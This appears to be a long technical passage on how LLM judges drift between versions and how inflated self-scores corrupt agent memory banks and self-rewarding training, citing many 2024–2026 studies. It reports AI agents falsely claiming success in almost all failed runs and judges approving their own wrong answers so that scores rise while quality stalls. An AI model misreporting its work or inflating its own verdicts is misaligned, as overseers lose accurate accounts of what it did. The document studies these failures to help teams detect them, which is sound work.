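Zhang and Yang tested whether a new judge version shifts all scores alike. They had old and new versions of three open models score up to 348 fixed research proposals, 48 of which served as the reference set. The table gives the average shift in standard deviations, each calculated within its own set of proposals:

| Change of version | Reference set | Other proposals |
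|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |

Qwen's shift was similar in both sets. Gemma's was much smaller outside the reference set, where it could have been chance. The average also combined movements in opposite directions. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Subtracting a single number from every score would move one of these groups further from its old scores.

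Mistral's average shift means very little, because the new version gave 93 percent of the other proposals the same score. Its comments still discussed each proposal's particular flaws, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores.

Zhang and Yang tested whether the shift could be corrected. They estimated it from 40 reference proposals, then used the old version's scores for other proposals to predict the new version's. Subtracting the average shift gave worse predictions than using the old scores unchanged. The average error rose from 0.83 to 0.87 points for Qwen and from 1.01 to 1.20 for Gemma.

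Averages were easier to correct than individual scores, at least for Qwen. When Zhang and Yang fitted a straight-line correction to 80 randomly chosen proposals, it typically removed 81 percent of Qwen's average shift on the remaining proposals, but only 25 percent of Gemma's. Correcting a monthly average is therefore reasonable when the shift is similar for weak and strong outputs and for each topic, but correcting the score of a single reply, such as the one about headphones, is not.

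They propose a check of about 200 judge calls before a team adopts a new version:

| Sign on the reference set | Likely change | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the scores are identical, or good and flawed outputs score about the same | The judge no longer distinguishes quality | Do not use the new version |
| Outputs change places more than when one version scores them twice | The judge weighs qualities differently | Re-score the old outputs or keep the old judge |
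| The order holds but many outputs cross the pass mark | The judge is stricter or more lenient overall | Correct the scores |

Zhang and Yang set the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data, then applied them unchanged to two pairs of commercial models. The change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 met the criteria for correction. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the reference set and 0.73 stricter on the wider pool. The two versions disagreed about whether a proposal passed in 33 percent of cases, and a correction fitted to the reference set reduced this to 19 percent.

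### Whether the newer judge is more accurate

The shop can't tell from a measured shift alone which version to believe, but the human labels give some guidance. If they average 3.2 for the reference set in the example, November's judge scored 0.4 points too high on average and December's only 0.1. But a judge can match the human average while making large errors on individual replies, so the shop should also compare the scores reply by reply.

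When a result changes after a team replaces its judge, the new judge may be more capable, have different biases or do worse on some kinds of cases. The software around it may also handle its answers differently. The team cannot tell these causes apart from a single accuracy figure. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) calls this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity.

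One study compared eight judges on four sets of existing answers with known labels. Four were Qwen3 models of increasing size, and four were successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both when the smallest Qwen model was replaced with the next size up. On one test with deliberately misleading answers, that change raised accuracy from 46 to 62 percent. None of the nine comparisons between MiniMax releases showed a reliable difference.

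The MiniMax releases are still not interchangeable in a score history, because two judges can be right equally often yet disagree about which replies are good. A more accurate judge may also keep old biases. The newest MiniMax release had the highest accuracy of any judge on one of the four sets, but it changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

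In the study's experiment where judges debated each other, the program recorded "A" as the first verdict whenever it could not read a judge's answer, and it did not track how often this happened. A new judge model that formats its answers differently could therefore appear to prefer A. The shop should log the judge's raw answer, whether the program could read it, and what the program recorded if it could not.

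### What a reference set cannot detect

A reference set reveals drift only on the kinds of output it contains. If the shop starts selling hearing aids, the set may have no replies about them. The judge could then become too lenient on medical claims without changing any reference score. Drift on rare topics is almost as hard to detect. If one reply in ten concerns repairs and the judge becomes 0.5 points stricter only on those, the average score falls by only 0.05. Li pooled all topics in the judge test to keep it sensitive to general changes, but this means it misses more changes confined to one topic.

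The average score can also stay the same when the judge has changed, for example if it scores half of the reference replies a point higher and the other half a point lower. The shop should therefore track the average size of the individual changes as well as their direction, and compare that size with the average change when one judge version scores the set twice.

Human labels can go out of date. Suppose the shop decides in January to accept returns of opened headphones. A judge with the new policy should now score the headphones reply high, but the old human label is still low, so the test would treat a correct score as drift. When a policy changes, people need to relabel the affected replies, and the shop needs a new baseline.

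Even an unchanged judge can become less suitable as customers ask about new things. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) also calls this "judge drift", defining it as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with people as the cases change. Re-scoring old replies cannot reveal it, because the judge still scores them as it always did. In experiments on online-shopping conversations in German and English, a program periodically rewrote the judge's prompt using recent human labels. This could restore agreement after the cases changed, but no single method or schedule worked best everywhere. Kleinkop and colleagues also warn that a prompt that fixes known errors may introduce new ones on cases the judge used to handle well. The judge therefore needs to re-score the reference set after each rewrite.

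Finding this kind of problem requires new human labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which at least three people label a fresh sample every week, with the same balance of categories. The system compares the judge's results with the spread among the human raters. When a week's cases are difficult, the raters disagree more, so the judge can differ from them more before the system raises an alarm. The judge stayed within the limits throughout a large online trial, which is reassuring about that judge, but it means the trial didn't test the alarm on real drift.

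The weekly samples then join the system's labelled data. If the shop also added new replies to its reference set, harder ones could lower the set's average score even if the judge hadn't changed. The shop should keep calculating the shift from the original replies and give each new group its own baseline.

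## How wrong scores spread when an agent reuses its history

If only people read the score history, a wrong score misleads a report. If the agent reads it too, the error can reach customers and return to the record as fresh evidence. The loop has four steps:

1. The agent answers a question, a judge scores the answer, and the software stores both in the memory bank.
2. A similar question arrives, and the agent retrieves the stored answers to the most similar earlier ones.
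3. The agent reads these answers with their scores and relies most on the high-scoring ones.
4. It writes a new answer, which the judge scores and the software stores.

Suppose a customer asks about opened earbuds a week after the headphones reply got its first score of 8. The agent finds that reply, sees the 8 and tells the customer she can return them too. The judge still has no returns policy to check against and gives another 8. The bank now holds two well-scored replies that agree, and the agent will probably retrieve both for the next question about opened electronics.

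### Being retrieved more and being trusted more

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, split the influence of a stored answer into two factors:

influence = probability of retrieval × trust in the answer, given its score

An inflated score can make an agent retrieve wrong answers more often. Suppose a bank of past answers holds 80 correct answers scored 1 and 20 wrong answers scored 0. The software draws answers at random with weights of e^(score/T), where a smaller T favours high scores more strongly. With T = 0.5, a correct answer has a weight of 7.4 and a wrong one a weight of 1, so wrong answers make up 3 percent of retrievals. If a lenient judge also scores the wrong answers 1, they make up 20 percent.

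Many agents retrieve past answers by similarity alone, so an answer's score doesn't affect whether they find it, but it can still affect how they use it. If an agent relies three times as heavily on answers marked "correct" as on answers marked "wrong", wrongly marking an answer "correct" triples its influence each time the agent retrieves it. Removing scores from the search therefore doesn't stop wrong scores from influencing the agent if it can still read them.

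Agents also copy stored answers that carry no score at all. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. It becomes more common as the bank grows, because close matches become easier to find. They tested three agents, built mainly on GPT-4o-mini, with different rules for what could enter the bank. The table shows how often each agent succeeded:

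| What enters the memory bank | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that pass a check against the correct one | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored every output performed worse than agents that kept only their fixed examples. Using a language model as the judge helped a great deal with hospital records, but the driving agent did worse than it had with its fixed examples. For driving, the researchers also ran versions that stored the correct route instead of the agent's own. Without a strict check, the gap between the normal and corrected versions widened over time, which suggests that errors were building up in the stored examples.

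### Re-scoring a bank of wrong answers

More errors enter the bank when the judge is lenient. Asadolahi and colleagues had models answer factual questions and then mark their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31 percent of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41 percent and GPT-5.4-mini 54 percent. The method for establishing the correct answers differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Cues that the model wrote the answer may explain some of the leniency, but a model that believes a wrong fact would probably approve it whoever wrote it.

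The researchers then re-scored stored answers, which few studies have done. They took 300 answers by Claude Haiku 4.5, had a second judge check them, and lowered the stored scores of any it found suspect. The correlation between stored scores and the truth started at 0.22, and a useful second judge should raise it.

| Second judge | Correlation of its errors with the first judge's | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Stored scores' correlation with the truth afterwards |
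|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, comparing repeated answers | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Same model, told to look for faults | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The larger GPT models tracked the truth better than the smallest one, but they also repeated more of Claude's mistakes. Combining the models did not help, because the errors of the two strongest had a correlation of 0.69. Even a weighting fitted to the correct answers, which requires already having those answers, reached a correlation of only 0.42 with the truth. When all three models agreed, they were right 21 percent of the time.

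Claude had approved 144 of the 300 answers, and only 15 of those were correct. The check against retrieved evidence demoted 123 of the 129 wrong ones and none of the 15 correct ones. Demoting 123 answers at random lowered the correlation by 0.16, so the number of demotions does not explain the gain.

This bank was unusually bad. Its starting correlation of 0.22 implies that only about 16 of the 300 answers were correct and that Claude had approved about 45 percent of the wrong ones, so it cannot be the set that gave the 31 percent figure. Factual questions also suit this kind of check, because a document usually contains the answer. The returns policy does for the headphones reply, but no comparable document exists for a reply whose fault is a cold tone.

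### What a second judge must add

Asadolahi and colleagues call their condition for useful re-scoring the Error-Independence Assumption. It requires that the second judge track the truth and that its errors be independent of the first judge's.

Suppose the shop's first judge approves 40 of 100 wrong replies. Two candidates for second judge are equally lenient, each approving 40 of the same 100. The first candidate approves 16 of the 40 that the first judge approved and 24 of the 60 that it rejected, so it catches 24 of the first judge's 40 mistakes. The second candidate approves 32 of the 40 and 8 of the 60, so it catches only 8 mistakes, a third as many.

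The general result takes three steps. Let b be the error in the stored score, meaning the score minus the true value, and let v be the error in the second judge's score. The shop moves the stored score a fraction α of the way towards the second one, so the new error is

(1 − α)b + αv

Next, split the second judge's error into a part that follows the first judge's and a part, h, that is unrelated to it: v = βb + h. Substituting this gives

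new error = [1 − α(1 − β)]b + αh

Because b and h are uncorrelated, their variances add:

Var(new error) = [1 − α(1 − β)]² Var(b) + α² Var(h)

Suppose both judges' errors have a variance of 1 and the shop moves each score halfway (α = 0.5). If the second judge repeats none of the first judge's error (β = 0), the variance falls to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If β = 0.8, the part of the second judge's error that is unrelated to the first's has a variance of 0.36, and the overall variance falls only to 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. If β is 1 or more, the bracket is at least 1 for any α, so no step towards the second judge's score can reduce the variance. This is the earlier rule for averaging correlated scores, applied to two judges.

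Rescaling every score in the record cannot replace a second judge, because any formula that uses only the score will give a correct and an incorrect reply the same new number if both started with an 8. Asadolahi and colleagues tried several such formulas on 50 factual answers, and the ranking did not change.

The error correlation in the table can overstate how many mistakes judges share when many replies are correct. A pass-or-fail judge can only score a wrong reply too high and a correct one too low, so two judges' errors tend to point the same way even if neither influences the other. If half the replies are correct and two unrelated judges each approve 90 percent of those and 40 percent of the wrong ones, their errors have a correlation of 0.27. In the Claude bank this effect was probably below 0.1, because so few answers were correct, and the correlations above 0.3 do point to shared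 mistakes. The shop's bank should contain mostly correct replies, so the shop would do better to take the wrong replies in its reference set and count how many the second judge approves, separately for those the first judge approved and those it rejected.

### How feedback raises the share of wrong memories

Asadolahi and colleagues also modelled the whole loop. Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate rises with it:

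e = e₀ + κp

Here e₀ is the error rate when every trusted memory is correct, and κ, the coupling, is the increase when every one is wrong. If the judge approves a share ℓ of wrong answers (its leniency) and a share s of correct ones, the wrong share of newly trusted answers is

eℓ / [eℓ + (1 − e)s]

Take e₀ = 0.4, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.4 and s = 0.9. Without feedback, 400 of every 1,000 answers are wrong and the judge approves 160 of them. It also approves 540 of the 600 correct answers, so 160 of 700 trusted memories are wrong, or 23 percent. The agent then works from this bank, and its error rate rises. If each new batch of approved answers replaces the last, the figures develop like this:

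| Wrong share of trusted memories | Agent's next error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 23% | 49% |
| 30% | 51% |
| 32% | 52% |
| 33% (final level) | 53% |

If the bank keeps its old entries, it moves more slowly towards the same level. That level is where the new answers have the same wrong share as the bank, which means solving

κ(ℓ − s)p² + [e₀(ℓ − s) + s − κℓ]p − e₀ℓ = 0

With these numbers the equation is −0.19p² + 0.548p − 0.16 = 0, and p is 0.33.

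The coupling of 0.38 was measured on an agent that writes database queries, and the 0.9 matches that agent's judge. The two values of 0.4 are illustrative. The database agent had a base error of 0.32 and a leniency of 0.76, for which the model predicts a wrong share of 45 percent. The actual share was 42 percent, while the formula without feedback gives 28 percent. Asadolahi and colleagues conclude that feedback made the bank about 1.6 times as corrupt.

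That conclusion is probably too strong. The base error of 32 percent applies when all the retrieved memories are correct. The same agent with no memory was wrong 47.6 percent of the time. If the judge had been equally lenient towards those answers, 43 percent of the ones it approved would have been wrong without any feedback.

The coupling may also overstate how far bad memories mislead the agent. The researchers recalculated it for different numbers of retrieved memories without running the agent again. It was 0.38 for the four memories the agent had read and 0.44 for the nearest eight. The four extra memories cannot have misled the agent because it never saw them, so the stronger link suggests that the coupling arises partly because similar questions are hard for the same reasons. The coupling remained positive within each of three difficulty levels, but questions within a level can still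 differ a lot.

### A test on database queries

Correcting the scores and seeing whether the agent improves is a better test of cause and effect. Asadolahi and colleagues did this with BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that require a query to a real database. For each question, the agent read the four most similar past attempts, with their scores, then planned and wrote a query. The same model judged the result, and the attempt went into memory.

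The corrected version differed only in the stored scores. It demoted an attempt if the query

- failed, ran out of time or gave different results when run twice;
- returned nothing although the question called for an answer; or
- searched for a name or value that did not appear in the question, which suggests that the agent had copied it from another memory.

These checks did not need the correct answers or any extra model calls. About 90 percent of the attempts they flagged were wrong, compared with 46 percent of all attempts.

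| Memory | Correct queries, run 1 | Correct queries, run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-scored | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-scored, then corrected | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

The correction produced a statistically significant gain in both runs, which presented the questions in different orders. Even without it, self-scored memory beat no memory by 1.6 percentage points, although the judge approved 76 percent of wrong answers. The correction raised that benefit to 4.5 points, so inflated scores made memory less useful on this task but not harmful.

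Such checks can miss most errors and still be worth having. If demoting a wrong memory brings a gain g and demoting a correct one causes a loss h, demotion pays when the share of flagged memories that are wrong exceeds

h / (g + h)

If a correct memory helps three times as much as a wrong one harms, at least 75 percent of the flags must be right. The shop could flag replies that promise a refund its payment system later refuses. That would catch only some of the wrong replies, but it would flag few correct ones.

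### Errors that return in new memories

Correcting a stored answer does not correct the rules and answers the agent has since based on it. Suppose the agent reads the headphones reply, writes a general rule that customers can return opened electronics, and follows that rule in ten emails. When it later reviews those emails for lessons, it writes the same rule again. Deleting the first copy leaves the second in place. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

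Their remedy is to store only the records of what the agent did and how each task turned out. Before a new task, the agent can write guidance from the most relevant records, and the software discards it afterwards. They compared this with keeping the guidance for later tasks:

| Model and task | Success, guidance kept | Success, guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 26.7% | 54.7% |
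| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding helped in all four cases, but this does not prove that errors were spreading from old rules to new ones, because using a bad rule also harms the agent directly. Wang and colleagues looked for such spread by flagging rules whose use coincided with lower success. Rules that the agent wrote from records made under a flagged rule were usually more likely to be flagged too, by up to 55 percentage points. Task difficulty may also explain this, since hard tasks would lead to flags on both the old rules and the new ones.

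The remedy does not completely stop errors from spreading, because a record can preserve a wrong action after the guidance behind it is gone. The shop should therefore log which memories the agent read before each reply. When the headphones reply turns out to be wrong, the shop can use the log to find which later replies and rules to check first.

Agreement among stored answers is a poor substitute for such a check. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied an agent that adds its own answers to an append-only store and retrieves records from it to answer later questions. The agent was more likely to copy a false answer when more of the retrieved records were false. When 90 percent of the starting records were false, most of 220 runs ended with a store that was almost entirely false, a minority ended with one mostly free of false records, and few ended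 in between.

The first few steps usually decided whether a store ended up with mostly true or mostly false records, so an early check is more useful than a late one. Admitting only new records that passed a consistency check made the problem worse, because the check favoured the false majority. Labels showing where a record came from helped only if they were related to whether the record was true. The agents drew records at random, and ranking them by similarity instead changed the outcome considerably, so the exact figures depend on the search method.

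### Demotion, deletion and use counters

Operators can lower a suspect memory's score, remove the memory, or track how later tasks go when the agent reads it.

| Method | What it does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion | Lowers the score and keeps the text | The shop can reverse it, and the memory can serve as a warning | The agent may still copy the text |
| Deletion | Removes the memory from the bank | The agent can no longer copy it | Removes good memories if the judge is wrong, and leaves later copies |
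| Use counter | Counts successes and failures among tasks that used the memory | Can reveal a memory that has stopped working | Cannot show whether the memory caused the result |

Demoting a memory is safer than deleting it when the evidence is weak. In an append-only record, demotion means adding a new entry with a lower score. Deletion is better for memories that the agent would copy regardless of their score, but they may still have some influence afterward. *REM* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, can remove a retrieved record from the agent's context, but the agent's response to that record stays in the conversation.

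Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deleted a memory after a minimum number of uses if the tasks that used it had a low average score. When the scores came from a check against correct answers, deletion raised success from 38.9 to 42.7 percent on hospital records, from 50.9 to 51.8 percent on driving and from 63.3 to 67.7 percent on network attacks. But the rule can also spread scoring errors. When a language model both admitted memories and scored the tasks, deletion raised success slightly on hospital records but lowered it from 37.0 to 34.0 percent on driving and from 60.7 to 53.1 percent on network attacks.

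Deleting memories that the agent seldom retrieved was less risky. With the language-model judge, this shrank the three memory banks by 63 to 85 percent and lowered the success rate by about one percentage point. It saves space but does not test whether a memory is correct.

Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a simple counter called Memory Worth:

Memory Worth = successes / (successes + failures)

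Both counts matter, because 80 successes in 100 uses are much better evidence than 8 in 10. In a simulation with 100 memories drawn at random, the ranking by Memory Worth had a correlation of 0.89 with the memories' true usefulness after 10,000 tasks. Real agents do not draw memories at random, and the counter can then go badly wrong:

| Memory | Typical questions | Success without it | Success with it | Memory Worth |
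|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hard warranty disputes | 40% | 50% | 0.50 |
| B | Simple delivery questions | 90% | 88% | 0.88 |

In this invented case, A helps and B does slight harm, but a program that deletes memories with a low Memory Worth would remove A first. Simsek also simulated this problem and found that when retrieval depended on task difficulty, the correlation between Memory Worth and true usefulness fell to about −0.33. Counting only the hard tasks raised it to +0.14, which is still weak.

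A pruning method that Wang and colleagues tested has a further flaw, because it can rank heavily used rules above rules with higher success rates. It multiplied each rule's success rate by the logarithm of one plus its number of uses, then regularly deleted the lowest-scoring fifth of rules that the agent had used at least three times. A rule with 50 successes in 100 uses therefore outranks one with 5 in 5. In six comparisons, the system with this method did worse than plain storage of rules four times and better once. The system also changed how the agent retrieved and wrote rules, so the pruning may not be to blame.

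When the agent reads several memories at once, a counter that tracks results per memory also credits memories that didn't affect the result. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) acknowledges that its average reward per memory has this limitation. *MemCredit* (2026) instead defines a memory's value as the result with it minus the result without it, keeping the other memories the same. This value depends on the other memories. If two memories contain the same necessary fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a value of zero.

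Measuring the difference also takes extra runs, because an agent's record contains results only for the combinations of memories it used, as *UpliftMem* (2026) points out. The shop could withhold a memory at random from, say, one in ten of the questions that would normally retrieve it. The questions answered with the memory would then be about as difficult as those answered without it.

Another option is to have a judge read the log and decide whether the agent acted on a memory. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) gives such a judge strict rules. For example, the judge may not credit a warning just because the failure it warned about didn't happen. This takes less work than running the task again, but the counter then depends on a judge again.

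The result used to update the counter also needs an external check. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues, 2026) describes SelfSuite, which keeps counters of each lesson's uses, successes and failures. The agent's own model judges what counts as a success, but it also reads the resulting state of the database or app, so it has more evidence than the agent's account alone. The experiments did not test the counters separately. Removing the whole memory lowered success by 6.4 points on average, but in two of five runs the agent did better without it.

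An agent's own report can be almost useless for deciding which memories to credit. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) let agents complete a task successfully, then changed the tool without telling them, for example by renaming the field for a meeting's participants. When the documentation gave the permitted values but not their meaning, agents succeeded 63 percent of the time without earlier experience, 100 percent with valid experience and 23 percent with outdated experience. Even with complete documentation, agents reported that they had done the task in 347 of 348 failed runs. A counter that relied on these reports would have credited the outdated memory almost every time.

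Removing false memories does not make the remaining ones useful. Besides drawing lessons from chance results, agents often misread real failures. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inspected lessons that Qwen3.5-27B, using ReasoningBank, had written from failed household tasks. In 46.5 percent of memory updates, the model had missed or invented the cause of the failure. The researchers then tested five combinations of model and task, keeping only lessons that people had verified as correct. The agents solved somewhat more of the failed tasks that the lessons came from, but in four of the five combinations they did no better on new tasks than agents without lessons.

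## Testing whether self-evaluation improves an agent

Researchers disagree about whether an agent can improve by learning from its own verdicts.

The argument for self-evaluation is that judging is often easier than producing. Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, while solving one can take an hour. A model that struggles to write a good reply to an angry customer may still recognise the better of two drafts. If it writes several drafts, keeps the best and learns from it, its typical reply moves closer to its best one. The judge doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it approves correct work more often than wrong work.

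The argument against self-evaluation is that learning from it removes only the mistakes the judge detects. The judge accepts the mistakes that remain, so scores can keep rising after the work has stopped improving. On this view, self-evaluation needs to be checked against evidence that does not depend on the agent's or the judge's assessments.

The two arguments make different assumptions about the judge's errors. Suppose an agent answers half of its questions correctly, and the judge approves 90 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. After each round of learning, the agent's answers have the same mix of right and wrong as the answers the judge approved. If p is the share of correct answers and ℓ is the judge's leniency, the share of correct answers in the next round is

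0.9p / [0.9p + ℓ(1 − p)]

If every wrong answer has an independent 40 percent chance of approval in each round, ℓ stays at 0.4. If the judge instead always approves the same 40 percent of wrong answers and always rejects the others, only those 40 percent remain after the first round, and ℓ rises to 1.

| Rounds of learning | Random errors: correct | Random errors: approved | Repeated errors: correct | Repeated errors: approved |
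|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| 1 | 69% | 75% | 69% | 93% |
| 2 | 84% | 82% | 67% | 93% |
| 3 | 92% | 86% | 65% | 94% |

The approval rate rises in both cases but ends up higher for the agent that has stopped improving, so a team that looked only at this rate would choose the worse agent.

### Training on a model's own scores

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, put the argument for self-evaluation into practice. Each round of their training has four steps:

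1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model scores the answers.
3. The program pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.
4. Training makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable and the other less probable. The updated model then starts the next round.

After three rounds, Llama 2 70B did better than Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chatbot questions. It also became a better judge. But AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model to compare answers, so this result shows only that another language model preferred the new answers. They may not have been correct more often.

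*Self-Rewarding* trains the model to write better answers but not directly to judge them better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a step in which the model compares two of its own judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. Training then uses comparisons of both answers and judgments. The starting model, Llama 3 8B, had a length-corrected win rate of 22.9 percent against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. Four rounds of training raised this to 39.4 percent, compared with 35.5 percent for self-rewarding training with the same safeguards against long answers. In both versions, the model first learned to judge from answers that people had ranked.

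The judge also became more lenient. After two rounds, its average score for answers by the original model had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although that model had not changed. The added step is the likely cause. The model at first preferred the judgment that gave the higher score in 63 percent of comparisons, but after one round of training it did so in 98 percent. If the shop trained its judge this way and relabelled its old replies after each round, the replies would seem to keep improving.

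The judge's leniency would not matter if it ranked answers well, but its ranking hardly improved on one important test. When GPT-4 had a clear preference between two of the original model's answers, the judge agreed with GPT-4 56.0 percent of the time before training and 57.4 percent after four rounds.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the gains, but its training loop uses the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer as the reward, not a written verdict. Such training reinforces answers to which the model already assigns high probability, so it should help only where the more probable answer is also the better one.

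### When a model's two rewards disagree

Training of this kind gives a model two ways to rate an answer. One is the written verdict it gives as a judge. The other is implicit in the training itself, which makes preferred answers more probable:

implicit reward = β × log(probability under the current model / probability under a reference model)

Here β is a constant. If training doubled the probability of answer A and left the probability of answer B unchanged, A has the higher implicit reward. A well-trained model should also favour A in its written verdict.

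Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that a small Mistral model's two internal rewards disagreed on 48 to 52 percent of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. They also found that ordinary self-rewarding training could look more successful than it was. Three rounds raised an instruction-tuned Mistral model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16 to 28 percent, but its answers almost doubled in length. After correcting for length, the win rate rose only from 23.5 to 24.0 percent.

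The remedy trains the two rewards to agree and trains the model only on pairs where they do. This raised the length-corrected win rate from 22 to 35 percent for the same Mistral version and from 11 to 25 percent for a weaker model. The weaker model reached only 16 percent when it learned from a separate, well-regarded reward model. This is good evidence for self-evaluation, because the model improved more from its own filtered verdicts than from an outside judge's. The verdicts were also more accurate on a labelled test when the two rewards agreed.

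The gains did not extend to questions with a definite answer. The weaker model solved 36.6 percent of a set of school maths problems before training and 36.5 percent after. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gentle training on prompts that had little to do with maths. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly at maths, and has the model judge each step of a solution separately.

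All these methods score new answers in each round. They test whether a model can learn from its own verdicts, but not whether re-scoring stored answers helps.

### Gains from memories that the agent judged itself

ReasoningBank provides more direct evidence about agents, because the same model does the tasks, judges the attempts and writes the lessons. On 684 web tasks, such as finding a product or changing a setting, Ouyang and colleagues compared it with an agent that had no memory:

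| Model | Success without memory | Success with ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |

These success rates come from the benchmark's own scoring, so a lenient judge could not have inflated them. The memory also helped with software bugs: Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 4.6 percentage points more of them with it than without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 3.4 points more.

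To see how much the judge's frequent mistakes on the online-shopping tasks mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced its verdicts with the true outcomes and then reversed a fixed share of them at random. Success was similar when 70, 80 or 90 percent of the verdicts were correct, and highest when all were. This suggests that memory can tolerate many wrong verdicts. But random reversals spread errors evenly over all kinds of tasks, while a real judge may make the same mistake on every similar task. The test therefore covers the more favourable of the two cases in the first table.

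The gain also can't be credited entirely to the verdicts, because an agent might benefit from notes about earlier tasks even if the success and failure labels were uninformative. In the database test, self-scored memory helped a little even though the judge approved most wrong answers.

### What RetroAgent learned from its environment

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, combined self-evaluation with training. After each attempt at a task, their agent estimates how much of the task it completed, predicts whether it succeeded and writes a lesson. It earns a bonus when its estimated progress beats its previous record:

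bonus = max(0, estimated progress − best success rate so far)

Suppose the agent has never completed a certain purchase but estimates that it got 60 percent of the way by finding the right product. It receives a bonus of 0.6 even though the attempt failed. If its best success rate on that task were already 0.5, it would receive only 0.1 for the same estimate.

The best version trained from Qwen2.5 7B completed 95.6 percent of household tasks, compared with 77.3 percent for an agent trained on task success alone. The figures were 82.3 and 66.9 percent on shopping tasks, 38.3 and 11.2 percent on a box-pushing puzzle, and 48.2 and 39.3 percent on Minesweeper.

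These gains are large, but many of the signals behind them came from the environment:

| Signal | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Reward for completing the task | Environment |
| Best success rate so far | Environment |
| Estimated progress | Agent's own assessment |
| Text of the lesson | Agent's own assessment |
| Usefulness of a stored lesson | Success of later attempts that used it |
| Reward for predicting success or failure | Agent's prediction, checked against the true outcome |

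Results on the shopping tasks help to separate these influences. Each figure is an average of three runs:

| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| Task success alone | 66.9% |
| Same, with a different way of adding up rewards over time | 74.7% |
| Same, plus a bonus based on actual success | 75.0% |
| Same, but with the bonus based on estimated progress | 79.7% |
| Full method, without training the agent's self-assessment | 75.8% |
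| Full method, with self-assessment trained on true outcomes | 82.3% |

The change in how rewards added up accounts for 7.8 points of the gain and is unrelated to self-evaluation. The bonus for estimated progress added another 5 points, but in that version the agent knew whether it had succeeded before it estimated its progress. In the last two versions of the full method, the agent did not know this beforehand. Without training on true outcomes, its self-assessment brought success to 75.8 percent, barely above the 74.7 percent without any self-assessment. With that training, success reached 82.3 percent. Individual runs varied by a few points, so the exact effects are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that self-assessment helped mainly when true outcomes informed it.

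The agent also needed continued training in self-assessment to keep its judgments accurate. In a version that received the true outcomes but did not train its self-assessment, the judgments became steadily less accurate as the agent got better at the tasks.

### An agent loop with three gates

The clearest test of the opposing argument is Park and Choi's experiment with an agent that edits a sign-up page. The agent could change the page, its text and the sign-up steps. Simulated users then responded to four features: the presence of a clear sign-up button, the size of the page, the number of sign-up steps and the length of the text. Neither the agent nor the judge had access to how much each feature affected the users' responses.

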